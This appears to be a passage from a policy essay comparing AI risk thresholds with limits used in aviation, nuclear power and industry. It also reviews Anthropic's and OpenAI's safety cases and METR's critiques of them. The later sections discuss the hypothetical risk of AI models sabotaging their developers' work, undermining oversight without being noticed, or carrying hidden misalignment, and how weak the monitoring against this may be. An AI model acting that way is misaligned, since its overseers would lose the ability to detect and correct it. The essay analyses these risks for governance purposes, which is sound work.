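Their main reason is that a capability is only a rough stand-in for harm. A company that looks at capabilities alone may even be too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences. If every field used the same unit, such as expected deaths, a company could check whether its cyber threshold allows more risk than its biological one. And a company that fixes its limit in advance can't so easily decide that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it.

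Koessler and colleagues still wouldn't let such a limit decide a release by itself, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a company that has to stay under a number has a reason to estimate low. They recommend that the company instead use the limit to help set a capability threshold, which it can test against. To do this, the company chooses a limit, maps how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. If risk estimates become more reliable, the limit itself could play a larger part in release decisions.

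Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the limit is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Five groups attempt such an attack each year, and a group that succeeds in the laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the other steps. A model would reach the limit if it raised each group's chance of laboratory success by 2 percentage points, because 5 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The capability threshold would then be a 2-percentage-point increase in laboratory success, which is far more definite than "meaningful" or "significant" help.

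It is also too small for any trial so far to measure. Even the largest laboratory trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. If 50 groups try each year instead of five, the threshold falls to 0.2 points. The number of groups comes from the historical record, or from a guess about how AI will change it, so the threshold still depends on history, but through the calculation rather than the wording. That is still an improvement, because a critic can dispute "five groups a year" and recalculate the threshold with a different number.

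### How other industries chose their limits

In American aviation, as Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The figure looks like a pure statement of principle, but regulators derived it from accident records. They had found about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

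*1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000*

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual British rule is that the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say this rule is vague and encourages too much caution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead compares the risk from reactors with everyday risks. Under a goal it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of being killed in other accidents.

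Those nuclear limits protect an individual. For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often set the limit as a curve of frequency against deaths. For each number of deaths, *N*, the curve gives the maximum allowed frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. An operator estimates these frequencies for its own plant and compares them with the limit.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published one point for such a curve in 2001. It considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts commonly extend this point into a line on which an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The Dutch government long used a steeper line as a guide for hazardous plants, on which such an accident must be a hundred times as rare. If *F* is the highest tolerable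 frequency per year of accidents that kill *N* or more people, the British line is *F* = 0.01/*N* and the Dutch one is *F* = 0.001/*N*².

| Accident that kills at least | British line: at most once in | Dutch guide value: at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 50 people | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 100 people | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

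At 50 deaths, roughly where California's law begins, the Dutch value is 500 times stricter than the British one. The two countries have much the same kinds of plant, so evidence about accidents can hardly explain the gap. They differed mainly in how much worse they judged one large disaster to be than many small ones. The Health and Safety Executive also based the British figure partly on a precedent, the risk that society had tolerated around the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

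In these industries, history shapes the limit as well as the estimates. Regulators looked at the ordinary level of risk that people had tolerated, which is a different kind of history from COVID-19 or the CDC's list of agents. Companies that build AI have no comparable record.

The British line was not drawn with AI in mind, but if extended to 100,000 deaths, it would allow one event in 10 million years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI able to match the best virologists would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that large by 1.2 percentage points, which is 120,000 times the limit. If the starting chance were instead 0.005%, the lower quartile in the later survey, the same fivefold increase would still be 2,000 times the limit. The risk would therefore exceed the limit despite the forecasters' wide disagreement.

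A regulator would surely set a looser limit on risk for a technology that over a billion people use than for one chemical plant, but no forecaster can say how much looser.

### Who should choose the level

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting limits. Whoever sets a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much safety measures may cost, and choose how cautious to be under uncertainty. Knowing a model well does not settle these questions, and a company earns money from a release while other people carry most of the risk. But regulators know less about the models and move more slowly than companies. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, the manufacturer calculates whether its design meets it, and the regulator checks the calculation. That division seems right for AI too, although it requires calculations that the regulator can check.

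Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that companies, governments and outside groups deliberate together. They tested their proposals at a roundtable and a workshop with people from all three groups. Their idea of an intolerable risk is much broader than the companies', covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight, but also large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They widened it after their first draft, partly because participants expected much of the harm to build up gradually as AI systems spread through important fields. Harm that builds up this way could not be measured against a single disaster.

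Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins, and would rather set thresholds that are "good, not perfect" than wait a long time for better data. They doubt that probabilities can provide a clear threshold, because estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. They would judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" by comparing it with a base case, so the past still serves as the baseline. The main weakness is that they recommend thresholds for some outcomes but explicitly leave it to others to set the red lines.

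The European Union's Code of Practice has legal backing. A company that signs must define tiers of risk, which may use estimates of risk as well as capabilities. It must also explain what would make each systemic risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code therefore requires a company to have acceptance criteria but largely lets it choose them. For biology, OpenAI reused its existing thresholds, which kept the comparison with the tools of 2021.

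On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. American minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both steps implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. The standards could specify who must review a release and what records to keep without specifying how much risk is too much, so they may well leave that decision to the companies.

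The companies say they want binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national regulation, but calls for it to be "capability-based". This would give capability thresholds the force of law without necessarily adding a limit on risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and argues that AI risk is not a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This argument is a good reason not to treat a past rate as a prediction, but it doesn't count against risk thresholds, since a risk estimate can include the effect of safeguards.

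OpenAI proposed on 30 November to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would make present-day people, rather than past disasters, the reference point for a threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of the evidence that a model has reached a limit. It has not said where the first limit should be. Perplexity can show that a model is better than its predecessors, but someone would still have to determine what level is dangerous.

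### Arguments in place of lists

Since February 2026, Anthropic has asked for a "strong argument" at each threshold instead of a fixed list of safeguards. At the lower weapons threshold, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. For AI systems with extensive access inside an important organisation, the developer should argue that the systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

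These thresholds describe risk in words. "Significantly more likely" compares two probabilities without giving either, so a reader cannot tell whether an increase from one in a million to ten in a million would count. The word "more" also requires a starting rate, which for attacks with weapons can only come from the historical record or from a forecast.

An argument is more flexible than a list, but it can fail if one of its premises is false. Anthropic's main protection at the lower weapons threshold is a set of filters that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A reader who checked only the logic of Anthropic's case during that time would not have discovered that the filters were off.

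The "strong argument" is also a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to hold itself to it only if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. In that case, it will delay development until it can make the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for dropping its earlier commitment to pause, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

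OpenAI applies a similar idea earlier, during training. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 call for safety documentation that would ideally amount to a safety case like those that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee, and it doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

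The procedure is more concrete than the standard of proof. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps:

- The training team explains how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
- A colleague from outside the author's role writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the team has to answer it.
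- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

The dissenting report is the best part of this, since someone is paid to find the flaw. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines do not state how much risk should lead them to use it. Past incidents matter a great deal here because the monitoring has to catch known types of misbehaviour, and it could miss a new type. The stricter approach does seem to have a downside for OpenAI, which reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its requirements were slowing releases.

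### Did Anthropic's argument persuade METR?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the most developed argument of this kind. Anthropic makes eight claims about the danger that its own models might sabotage its work. The first is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without being noticed. Others are that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely, that Anthropic would probably stop most of the harm from less pervasive misalignment, and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, whereas in February it had called the risk very low.

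Three METR researchers examined this case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

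So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but were unconvinced by much of the argument. In effect, they were still relying on a capability threshold, and a case that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as later models improve.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

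Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, rather than past disasters, as one reason to think hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, the earlier models would be poor evidence about the new one, much as natural epidemics may be poor evidence about an engineered disease.

METR's reviews of a second argument, about automated AI research, have had more effect on the text. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic then planned revisions. METR had far more access for the August report, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but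 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which compares the pace of AI progress with the pace before AI contributed much. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

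The distinction could affect outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Read literally, the policy does not require a review for a finding about future models, although Anthropic has sought reviews anyway.

A reviewer with good access may still be unable to share the evidence with readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though much of that evidence was open to several interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

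*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is the wrong order. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, so auditing them achieves little. She argues that outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. METR would gain work from this, but the argument fits its experience with Anthropic. The obstacle is that some of the evidence is commercially valuable and possibly dangerous. Anthropic, for example, said its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers.
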